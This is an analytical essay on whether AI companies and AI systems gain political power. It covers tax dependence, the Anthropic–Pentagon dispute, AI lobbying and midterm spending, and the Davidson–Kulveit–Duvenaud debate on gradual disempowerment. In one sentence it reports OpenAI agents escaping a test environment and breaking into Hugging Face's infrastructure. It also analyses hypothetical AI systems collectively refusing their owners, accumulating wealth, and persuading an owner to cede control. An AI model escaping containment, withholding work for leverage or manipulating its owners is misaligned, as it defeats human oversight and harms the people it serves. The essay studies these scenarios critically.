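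Governments can also let people keep the vote but give it little power. After 1870, every man over 25 in the German Empire could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in much of the countryside. When Louis Napoleon seized power in France in December 1851, he restored the votes that the Assembly had taken away the year before, then ruled for almost a decade with a parliament that could barely oppose him. Both governments still needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so neither case shows votes losing their power because the voters were no longer needed. But both show that counting voters would be a poor way to tell whether citizens had kept their political voice.

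## What AI firms obtain from governments today

Suppose a minister exempts an AI company from a safety rule. She may fear losing the tax it pays, or the army may depend on its software. The company may have paid for her party's advertisements. Or her officials may understand the technology so poorly that they asked the company to draft the rule.

All four routes get the company the same exemption, but some fit bargaining theory better than others. The government needs tax revenue and military software, and the company might withhold them. Knowledge can work the same way if officials can't get it elsewhere. Campaign money mainly helps the minister keep her job, and the state could manage without it. To find out which route a company used, it helps to ask what each side gave and what it could have refused to give.

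### Who pays for the US government

The US government still lives mostly on taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026), which uses Treasury data, gives these shares of federal revenue for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and for the first nine months of the next one:

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
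|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Social insurance and retirement taxes | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| Customs duties | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Other | 3.5% | 3.1% |

Corporate tax supplies less than a tenth of federal revenue, and AI companies pay only a fraction of it. Two of the best-known have little profit to tax. The Russian technology site ixbt reported in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion. Chipmakers and cloud companies are far more profitable, and individual income tax includes tax on share awards and investment gains, so the AI boom brings in more than corporate tax alone suggests, though budget tables don't show how much more.

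US corporate tax raised $381 billion in fiscal 2026, about $70 billion less than the year before. UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*, citing CNBC, attributes the fall to tax cuts that Congress passed in 2025. The law lets companies deduct the full cost of much new equipment at once, which is very useful to those filling data centres with chips. This could be the kind of concession that Bates and Lien expect mobile taxpayers to get. But companies outside AI, such as those buying tractors, could take the same deduction. Calling it a bargain with AI owners would require evidence that they would otherwise have built abroad and that Congress acted for that reason.

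The government was short of money. It borrowed about five times as much in fiscal 2026 as it collected in corporate tax, and Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt, the Treasury borrowed more than*, reports that the borrowing continued in October at over $100 billion a week. If political voice depended only on who supplied the government with money, the Treasury's lenders would have much more of it than AI companies.

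Governments can depend on companies for investment as well as tax. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials defer to business without much lobbying because they will get the blame if investment stops and people lose their jobs. AI companies' investment may matter more today than their tax payments. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in late October, progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends in a crash. Nobody had proposed a bailout, but the sponsors evidently thought a future government might find one hard to refuse.

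Ireland is closer to fiscal dependence on a few technology companies. About ten multinationals, mostly American, pay more than half of its corporation tax, which has lately supplied over a quarter of all its tax revenue. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland up to €13 billion in back taxes, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. It was defending its right to set its own tax rules, but it would probably not have fought so hard to refuse the money if it had not also been concerned about how other companies would react. There is no known comparable case involving AI companies and the US Treasury.

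### A contract both sides could do without

In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that in February 2026, after neither side gave way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation, previously reserved for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

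Both sides could have survived without the contract. Its maximum value was little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the department had three other suppliers. The designation was a much bigger threat because it extended to Anthropic's business with other companies, and no ordinary customer could have made such a threat.

On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Four weeks later, the department won a separate case over a designation under a different rule. The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors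 from using it in defence work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Other agencies could still use Claude under this ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The two courts also disagreed about what the department had to fear. Lin found that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology worked, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if asked. The majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it doing work the military considered necessary. The ability to make such a change is the same kind of power that Musk had over Ukraine's drones. The department was trying to remove a supplier before becoming too dependent on it, which is the sensible course under bargaining theory.

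Anthropic kept its terms and lost the defence department as a customer, so the dispute is poor evidence that military dependence has given AI companies a political voice. It is slightly better evidence that governments anticipate the danger of such dependence. But the department had four suppliers in 2025, and a defence secretary with only one might accept that supplier's terms.

Civilian agencies have accepted AI tools on terms that look generous. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their business products for $1. The price suggests that the companies wanted the government's business more than the government needed their products. But a cheap first year is also a well-known way to make a customer dependent, because an office that has rebuilt its work around a product may find it hard to go back.

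### Promises and the people who can check them

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

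Under the accord, the companies gave up little that they couldn't take back later. The government gave up no legal power, since Congress could still impose the same or stricter duties. In practice, though, politicians who dislike regulation can cite the accord when others demand it. Either side could have refused. A company that stayed away would have risked annoying the president, and he could have asked for a statute instead. The accord is evidence that AI executives have access to the president, but not of which of the four routes gave them that access.

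The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, left the companies less choice. Infobae reports that it sent civil demands to Anthropic and OpenAI for information about safety incidents and privacy policies. In the bargaining model, what matters is how much knowledge a government can take without the owner's cooperation. A government can demand documents fairly easily but has more trouble understanding them, and an engineer under a legal order can answer only the exact question asked. The gap between R and S may therefore be wider for expertise than for money, because an official can often see that a tax payment is too small but may not notice that she failed to ask a necessary question.

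This gives AI companies a voice even with officials who want to regulate them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the same quarter, OpenAI was talking to Congress, the White House and several departments about how to evaluate the cyber abilities of its most advanced models. Officials had good reason to seek a second opinion, but also to listen to OpenAI, because it knew a great deal about the subject, including what had just gone wrong.

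OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on outside review of AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and it offered developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. In return for their support and for accepting some inspection, the companies would have gained legal protection from SB 813 as introduced, and AB 1405 would have made an auditor's approval worth more to their customers.

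Under SB 813, a company could have chosen not to seek certification and gone without the legal defence. California had the stronger position, because it could require audits without offering any protection, and a company that wants Californian customers can't avoid Californian law by moving its servers. The companies may have supported these bills because they preferred them to whatever might come next, so their support doesn't prove that they had captured the state. Companies have had better results from opposing a California bill, though their opposition may not have decided the outcome. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

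California is also the American state whose finances are most exposed to the AI industry. The richest 1% of its taxpayers usually pay about 40% to 50% of its income tax, and many of them made their money in technology. Yet California has gone further than most states in regulating AI. A simple theory of fiscal dependence would predict the opposite, because a governor might worry about driving those taxpayers away.

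### What campaign money bought in the midterms

AI companies spend record sums on lobbying in Washington, but the sums are small for companies of their size. In filings for the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the total at about $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any of the three (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

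AI firms' spending on lobbying is growing fast but is still small relative to their revenue. Nvidia spent $640,000 in all of 2024 and over $6 million in the first nine months of 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites the *Financial Times*' finding that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own. Still, Anthropic spent only a little over $1 on lobbying for every $10,000 of revenue in the third quarter. Sums this small probably don't buy favours by themselves. Lobbyists are more likely valuable because officials already want to hear from the company, for instance because they need its knowledge.

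Much more money went into the November elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks specialised in AI. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic funds in part, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results for Congress:

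| Network | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has an impressive record, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, and some had said little about AI. Close races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the spending of AI and cryptocurrency committees and found that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her figures don't separate the two industries, so they can't show how AI money did alone.

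Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two committees linked to the AI industry had spent $4.8 million to support her (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever the committees did.

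Leading the Future had concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and money should go further. Its biggest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so AI owners were funding both sides, and the side with more money lost. AI owners don't bargain with the government as a single party, because they disagree about what policy they want from it, and each side can spend a fortune cancelling out the other.

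Publicity may have made the money less useful. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used official records to track spending by the two largest AI networks. By his count, as relayed by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. He attributes the retreat to public dislike of data centres and AI itself.

Counting winners also leaves out any effect the money has between elections. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent in one Manhattan primary might drop an AI bill to avoid similar spending in her own. Leading the Future's operatives openly took their model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committees punish opponents partly so that other politicians will notice.

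### Whether the rich usually get their way

The best-known attempt to measure such influence, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), covers a period before super PACs existed. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. They estimated the views of people in the middle of the income distribution and of people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also coded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

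The preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted policy when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three in one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for elites and interest groups hardly changed, at 0.76 and 0.56. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four-fifths supported. Even the higher rate is below half because changes are much easier to block than to make in American government.

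Critics objected that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argued that, because of this overlap, average citizens can be well represented even if politicians pay more attention to the rich. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. He also pointed out that the model, with an R² of 0.074, explains little of why some proposals succeed.

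Gilens and Page can reply that getting what you want because richer people also want it is not influence. That is a good reply, and it would apply equally to the comfortable pensioner with no say. But the 185 disagreements are too few, and too evenly split, to support the popular summary that ordinary Americans have no influence. The finding is also about a different group of rich people from AI owners. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, and many such households live on salaries that AI could replace.

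Even if Gilens and Page are right that money buys a great deal of policy, that would only show that AI owners have more political voice than most people, and that the midterms are one of the places where they try to use it. It wouldn't show that the government makes concessions because it depends on AI revenue. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than both AI networks together, yet the US Treasury doesn't depend on cryptocurrency taxes. Rich industries bought influence long before AI, in countries funded almost entirely by taxes on people's work, so the same behaviour today can't confirm a theory about what happens when those taxes disappear.

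### Where voters and governments held out

Politicians still needed votes, which AI companies could not supply. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. In Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown campaigned on voters' unease about them and beat Republican incumbents (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Musk, who owns an AI company among other things, had spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas.

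AI may not have been why they won, since there was a national swing to the Democrats and polls suggested that most voters ranked other issues above AI. But politicians thought AI was worth campaigning on, and voters often influence politicians in this way. These voters also had jobs, electricity bills and neighbours, so the result is weak evidence of how much politicians would listen to a population that no longer worked.

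Texas has also used its control of the power grid, pausing approvals for data centres even though its politicians had spent years attracting them. A 2025 state law, SB 6, already allowed the grid operator to cut off large new users in an emergency. A company waiting for approval could build its own power station or try another state, but both take time, and a data centre earns nothing without electricity. The pause suggests that fear of losing investment does not always decide such matters, since Texas could have connected the data centres first and dealt with everyone else's power supply later. It is still a modest constraint, because it delays the companies without giving anyone else a say in what they build.

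The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, several hundred times what any AI company spends on lobbying in Washington in a quarter.

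A company can escape these powers only by giving up the customers, as with a tax on what customers buy. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A year later it declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, though it was still subject to the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, presumably because they wanted European customers and a simpler way to show compliance.

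The European Commission's strongest threat is to remove a model from the market, and that threat is more credible while Europeans can easily switch to another. If hospitals, banks and ministries all came to rely on the same American system, an order to withdraw it would hurt them before it hurt the company. The company might then get better terms from the Commission without paying more tax or funding political campaigns.

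## Why AI owners might lose influence as well

An AI company that Europe couldn't do without might get good terms from the European Commission, but its owners would benefit only if the company still did what they wanted. Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that aligned AI would leave owners with the income and officials with their formal powers. He asks for a concrete account of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power in those conditions.

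Everyone could lose control at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party's loss of control need not be another's gain. If a car's steering fails, the driver loses control and nobody gains it. Bargaining theories don't describe this kind of loss.

Bargaining theories imply that all humans lose influence only if another premise is added. The premise could be that AI systems become bargaining parties themselves, that owners keep their legal title but can't use it, that owners who stay in charge lose out to competitors, or that AI changes what owners want. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, have defended versions of these claims in online replies and interviews.

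### AI systems that can refuse

Bargaining theory doesn't require the parties to be human. If an AI system could withhold its work from its owner, as a merchant could withhold his money from a king, the theory would predict that the system gains a say over what the owner does.

Suppose an AI system earns its owner 100 a year when it cooperates (R). If it refuses, he can retrain it or install a rival system at a cost of 5, which leaves him with 95 (S). He should therefore give up no more than 5 to win its cooperation. A single copy has even less leverage, because another copy can replace it within minutes. But if every copy refuses for the same reason, and rival systems refuse too, S could fall close to zero, much as it would in a general strike.

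A system that bargains with its owner in this way is misaligned from his point of view, since it is holding out for something he doesn't want to give. He might have trained it to refuse some orders, such as illegal ones, but then when it refuses them it is doing what he trained it to do.

AI systems could also gain leverage by holding assets. Kulveit and colleagues write that some may "effectively own themselves", but don't explain how. A legislature could give AI systems the right to own property. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps could leave AIs controlling much of the economy. Some safety researchers have suggested paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. This may be sensible in each case, but it would give the systems money of their own.

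Davidson doesn't see why competition would push owners to give property to AI. An owner who wants to keep up with competitors can let his systems make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog post that Kulveit recommended to Davidson, is much more pessimistic about owners' prospects but agrees with him on this. It finds little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents and suggests that they would more likely come from mistakes, hostile humans or a slow increase in autonomy.

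Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that he thinks it would be unstable for the most productive and persuasive beings in a society to go without legal rights forever. The history of Russia's serfs and Louisiana's plantation workers gives some reason to doubt this. Both groups were highly productive, but this did not win them a political voice while other people could force them to work. AI systems that obeyed their owners would be in a weaker position than either group, because they would not want to resist.

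### Whether AI systems could grow rich

Davidson has two further answers in case AI systems do earn money. The first is that they would earn very little. Suppose it costs 10 a day to rent the hardware that runs a system, and customers pay 30 for its work. Anyone can start another copy, so competition pushes the price of the work down towards 10. All of that goes to the owner of the hardware, which leaves the system nothing to save.

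A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the same reasoning would give wrong answers in other cases. The commenter's examples were that humans came to dominate monkeys even though most humans lived close to subsistence, and that a few companies earn more than they spend and use the surplus to build lasting advantages, even though competition pushes companies' revenue towards their costs. Davidson accepts that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, though he thinks they might come close.

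*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains why AI agents might accumulate wealth even if humans owned everything at the start. Owners can take all the profit from what they lend or rent out only if they know what it is worth to each user. A landlord who knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield could charge a farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. He knew far less about what a factory on the same land would earn, so an industrialist could pay the rent and still make a fortune. AI agents in new industries might keep part of the gains for the same reason. They could then invest that money, and the original owners' share of wealth would shrink with each round of investment.

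How fast humans lose their share of wealth depends on how much of the gains on it goes to AI systems. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year and humans own all the wealth at the start. If 1% of each year's gains on human wealth goes to AI systems, which reinvest it at the same rate, the human share falls to half after about 760 years. If 20% goes to AI systems, it falls to half after 38 years. The blog post estimates that established owners capture less than half of new value in today's economy. At that rate, their share would fall from all wealth to half in about 15 years, but the newcomers who take the rest today are almost all human.

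Davidson also answers that humans could tax AI income at more than 50% and share out the money. In the example where a fifth of the gains leak, a 50% tax on everything AI systems earn would stop humans' share of all wealth from falling below 83%, and a 10% tax would stop it from falling below 36%. These figures assume that the tax doesn't slow growth and that the government can still collect it.

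Collecting it could be hard for technical reasons. For example, an AI-run company that buys extra computing power could report it as an investment, even if the AI was using the power for its own purposes. Kulveit raises the political objection that people who depend on taxes and property rights for their income depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce both. Davidson replied that the economy already depends completely on the state. It does, but people would find it harder to recover if the state failed them in an economy without human jobs, because they could not rebuild their savings by working, as workers can today.

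Insecure property alone wouldn't disempower all humans, though. When the Russian state took over the oil company Yukos, officials gained what its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, lost. Owners and officials would both lose influence only if AI systems also controlled the ministry that seized the property.

Duvenaud describes a slower way for people to lose what they own. If AI companies could earn far more from an acre of land than the family living on it, a tax based on the land's market value could force the family to sell. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep a small income forever, but he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position.

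### Kings and landlords

Kulveit's reply to Davidson relies more on the idea that people can keep formal powers but lose real control than on AI systems becoming rich. In Britain, for example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name. Its predecessors collected customs in the thirteenth century, when a king such as Edward I had a large say over the duties and could spend the money. Charles III does not set taxes or decide how the government spends them.

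Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thought the example worked against Kulveit, because British kings lost power through violence and the threat of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up power more peacefully because they had seen what could happen to them. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

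Violence explains the early losses better than the later ones. In November 1834 William IV dismissed a government that still had a majority in the House of Commons. His new prime minister, Robert Peel, failed to win a majority at the next election and resigned in April 1835. The king had to take the old prime minister back. Nobody took up arms against him, and he still had the legal right to choose his ministers, but they could no longer govern without the support of the Commons. Kulveit is right that someone can keep a title while losing control, and that it can happen quietly. But William lost control to members of Parliament, who could withhold money and votes. The example shows how an owner might lose influence to other humans, but not how all humans could lose it together.

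Duvenaud's preferred example is the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. According to the post Kulveit recommended, this was partly because it is hard to invest in an economy that is changing quickly. Much of the growth happens in companies that don't exist yet, so someone who owns a share of every established business can still miss it.

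This account understates how well the aristocracy did. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester in the 1760s, and the Grosvenors became enormously rich from land in London. Many great estates ran into serious trouble only after the 1870s, when cheap foreign grain pushed down farm rents. From 1894 the government also taxed inheritances more heavily. Aristocrats kept great wealth and influence for about a century after industrialisation began, and then lost much of it to foreign competition, taxes and voters.

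AI owners also differ from landlords because they already own the new kind of capital. They are more like the mill owners, at least until another kind of capital becomes more valuable than data centres and models. Duvenaud pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that ordinary people could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI directly because both companies were private. But restrictions like these also kept AI systems out, so they favoured the wealthy people and funds that could invest. AI owners would lose influence as a class, as the landlords did, only if AI systems took the industrialists' place. To do that, AI systems would need to own something or be able to withhold it.

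### Whom an institution's AI serves

Kulveit thinks Davidson has to make clear whom AI systems would serve if they replaced most of a government's officials. If they serve the American president personally, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. If they serve the American state in general, no particular human directs them, and officials end up approving whatever they propose. Kulveit expects the systems to serve institutions. He thinks that even now the head of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it, so he doubts that a few dozen people control such bodies in the way Davidson describes.

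Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Whether any human stays in charge depends on what it means for AI systems to serve the state. If they followed the state's laws, an individual minister would lose power, but a legislature could still redirect them by passing a new law. Humans would lose control only if the systems protected the state's budget and survival even against a legislature that wanted to shrink it. For that to happen, someone would have to train them to do so or fail to notice that they had started to.

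Law-abiding AI systems could still weaken a legislature that didn't understand its own laws. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might need yet more AI to review what AI officials decide. Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many of these problems. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow it, because such an AI could help people organise an effective protest or even a coup. He expects governments to keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave the public with restricted ones. If he is right, whoever directs the government's systems will gain power over everyone else.

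Companies have a similar gap between ownership and control. Shareholders often know little about what their companies do, while managers have more information and more reason to pay attention to any one business. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that the gap will widen when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow. Shareholders still receive most of the profits today, and might continue to. But an owner who collected dividends and could not change what the company does would be in much the same position as a comfortable pensioner with no say in government.

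Davidson doesn't think delegating decisions to AI is a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares leaving important decisions to them, when much more capable AI is available, to letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks an owner's control may even increase if the AI does what the owner would have wanted. This view is reasonable as long as the owner can still take the decision back.

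### When caution costs market share

Owners might find it expensive to keep that ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would fall behind companies that let AI systems decide. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes a similar pressure in finance, where investors may earn the most by pooling their capital and leaving decisions to a few agents, human or AI.

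A small difference in growth rates can greatly reduce an owner's share of wealth over time. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth. One lets his AI systems invest without checks, and his wealth grows by 10% a year. The other pays people to review her systems' decisions and waits for their answers, so hers grows by 8%. After 50 years she is 47 times richer than when she started, but she holds only about 29% of their combined wealth. If oversight cuts her growth to 5%, she is still 11 times richer, but she holds about 9%.

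The example assumes that oversight costs the same every year for half a century, but oversight might pay for itself by preventing expensive mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that starts from the opposite assumption, that AI does all the work of running businesses and everyone has equally good AI advisers. Everyone would then earn the same return, and each person's share of the world's wealth would stay where it was when human work lost its value.

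Even if oversight does slow growth, the other 71% of the wealth in the example still belongs to a human. Competition has concentrated power by moving wealth from a careful owner to a careless one. Humans in general lose influence only if the careless owner also loses control of his systems. If he ran a 2% risk of this each year, there would be a 64% chance that it had happened by year 50. If it did happen, systems that no human could redirect would hold most of the pair's wealth.

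A government could protect the careful owner by requiring both owners to pay for the same oversight. Each would then grow by 8% and keep its half. But the rule would have to cover all their competitors, including companies abroad. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure, because a country that insisted on human decisions in its army or its economy could fall behind a rival that didn't.

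### Whether a few dozen people could agree

Davidson thinks the leaders could agree on such rules because so few of them would need to agree. He counts two dominant countries and a small number of leading AI companies, with dozens of people in control. Figures from 2025 make his count of companies look plausible. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through software connections.

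He compares the leaders' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if both sides cheat from then on. Suppose two companies agree to keep humans in charge. Each earns 10 a year if both do so and 6 if neither does. If only one breaks the agreement, it earns 12 that year. It gains 2 once but then loses 4 in every later year, because the other company also stops keeping humans in charge. Both companies should therefore keep the agreement unless they care very little about the future.

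The agreement fails if cheating gives one side a permanent lead, or if the other side can't detect the cheating. Davidson raises the detection problem when making the best case for his opponents. Before a country's AI could trust a rival's AI, it would have to inspect how the rival had trained that AI. The rival would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass secrets home, and neither country can prove its system trustworthy without letting the other inspect it.

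Krueger adds that parties who cooperate have to divide the gain, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. Two governments might agree that an AI arms race was dangerous but disagree about who should stay ahead while it stopped. He also thinks leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, because those who refuse may lose their power long before the hundred years are over.

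Such a deal can look attractive to an impatient owner. If he values money next year 5% less than money now, a loss a century away counts for less than 1% of the same loss today. Davidson expects people to become more cautious once they are very comfortable and can expect to live much longer. He also objected that Krueger's story assumes misaligned AI, since an owner could otherwise hand his domain to a system that kept serving his interests. Krueger denied this and said people face trade-offs between the short and long term. Krueger is persuasive about leaders' impatience, but he doesn't explain why an owner with an obedient AI would have to choose between power now and control later.

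Duvenaud thinks good advice may not be enough. Before the First World War, many people could see the danger, and some of their efforts to avoid war made it more likely. He expects AI to help groups reach and enforce agreements, but he fears that humans will have lost much of their influence by then, leaving AI systems to coordinate without them. Davidson expects a gradual problem to give people time to understand and respond to it with AI's help.

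Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition and open conflict. He argues that societies would react to what they expected from AI, perhaps before it arrived. Kulveit and colleagues do explain that resistance might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that opponents play little part in their account. Owners who saw their control slipping would have the money and contacts to lead a strong opposition, though he doesn't claim that such resistance would always succeed.

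### What owners come to want

Owners will resist losing influence only if they still want to be in charge, and AI could change that desire. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI systems write most of what people read and serve as many of their friends and advisers, they could influence what even the richest owner wants.

Davidson replied that humans would keep control of culture as paying customers and as owners of the companies that produce it. He also expected people who fell for harmful content to do visibly badly, so that others would copy those who had avoided it. Kulveit answered that Davidson was taking customers' preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. He claimed that anonymous social media accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the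 people running them. Davidson responded that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced Musk's power, which is the kind of correction Davidson has in mind.

Another commenter compared AI-made culture with France before the Revolution, where the royal court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions. Very few writers were as witty, so aristocrats could not find an equally good one who flattered them. AI would end that shortage of good writers. If supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-written content, that 1% might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred. This would help an owner who wanted warnings, but flattery would be just as easy to find.

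Davidson worked out the most detailed version of the opposing case himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several competing groups of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. People who profit from handing decisions to AI adopt beliefs that justify it. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years, or decide that AI deserves to inherit the world, a view he calls successionism. Companies stop selling systems that tell customers unwelcome truths. In the end, people can compete only by using AI that gives them less than 1% of what it produces and keeps the rest for its own purposes.

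Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely. Radical cultural change often comes when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that people lose most of their cultural influence when they stop working, well before they die, and AI could put nearly everyone in that position. Davidson also thinks companies need AI to be truthful wherever someone can check the answer, and that this honesty might carry over to harder questions. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud considers why people might turn against alignment.

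An owner could give up control in this way even if her AI did everything she asked. Suppose she comes to believe that her company's AI systems should inherit it, and she signs it over to them. She gets what she wants, but she can't reverse the decision later. It would be odd to call her a victim if she had thought about it carefully for years. If the systems had spent those years persuading her in order to gain control of the company, they were misaligned. In an intermediate case, the systems told her what she liked to hear because that kept her as a customer, and nobody intended the result.

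### What each side means by misaligned

The premises differ in how much they depend on AI that works against its owner.

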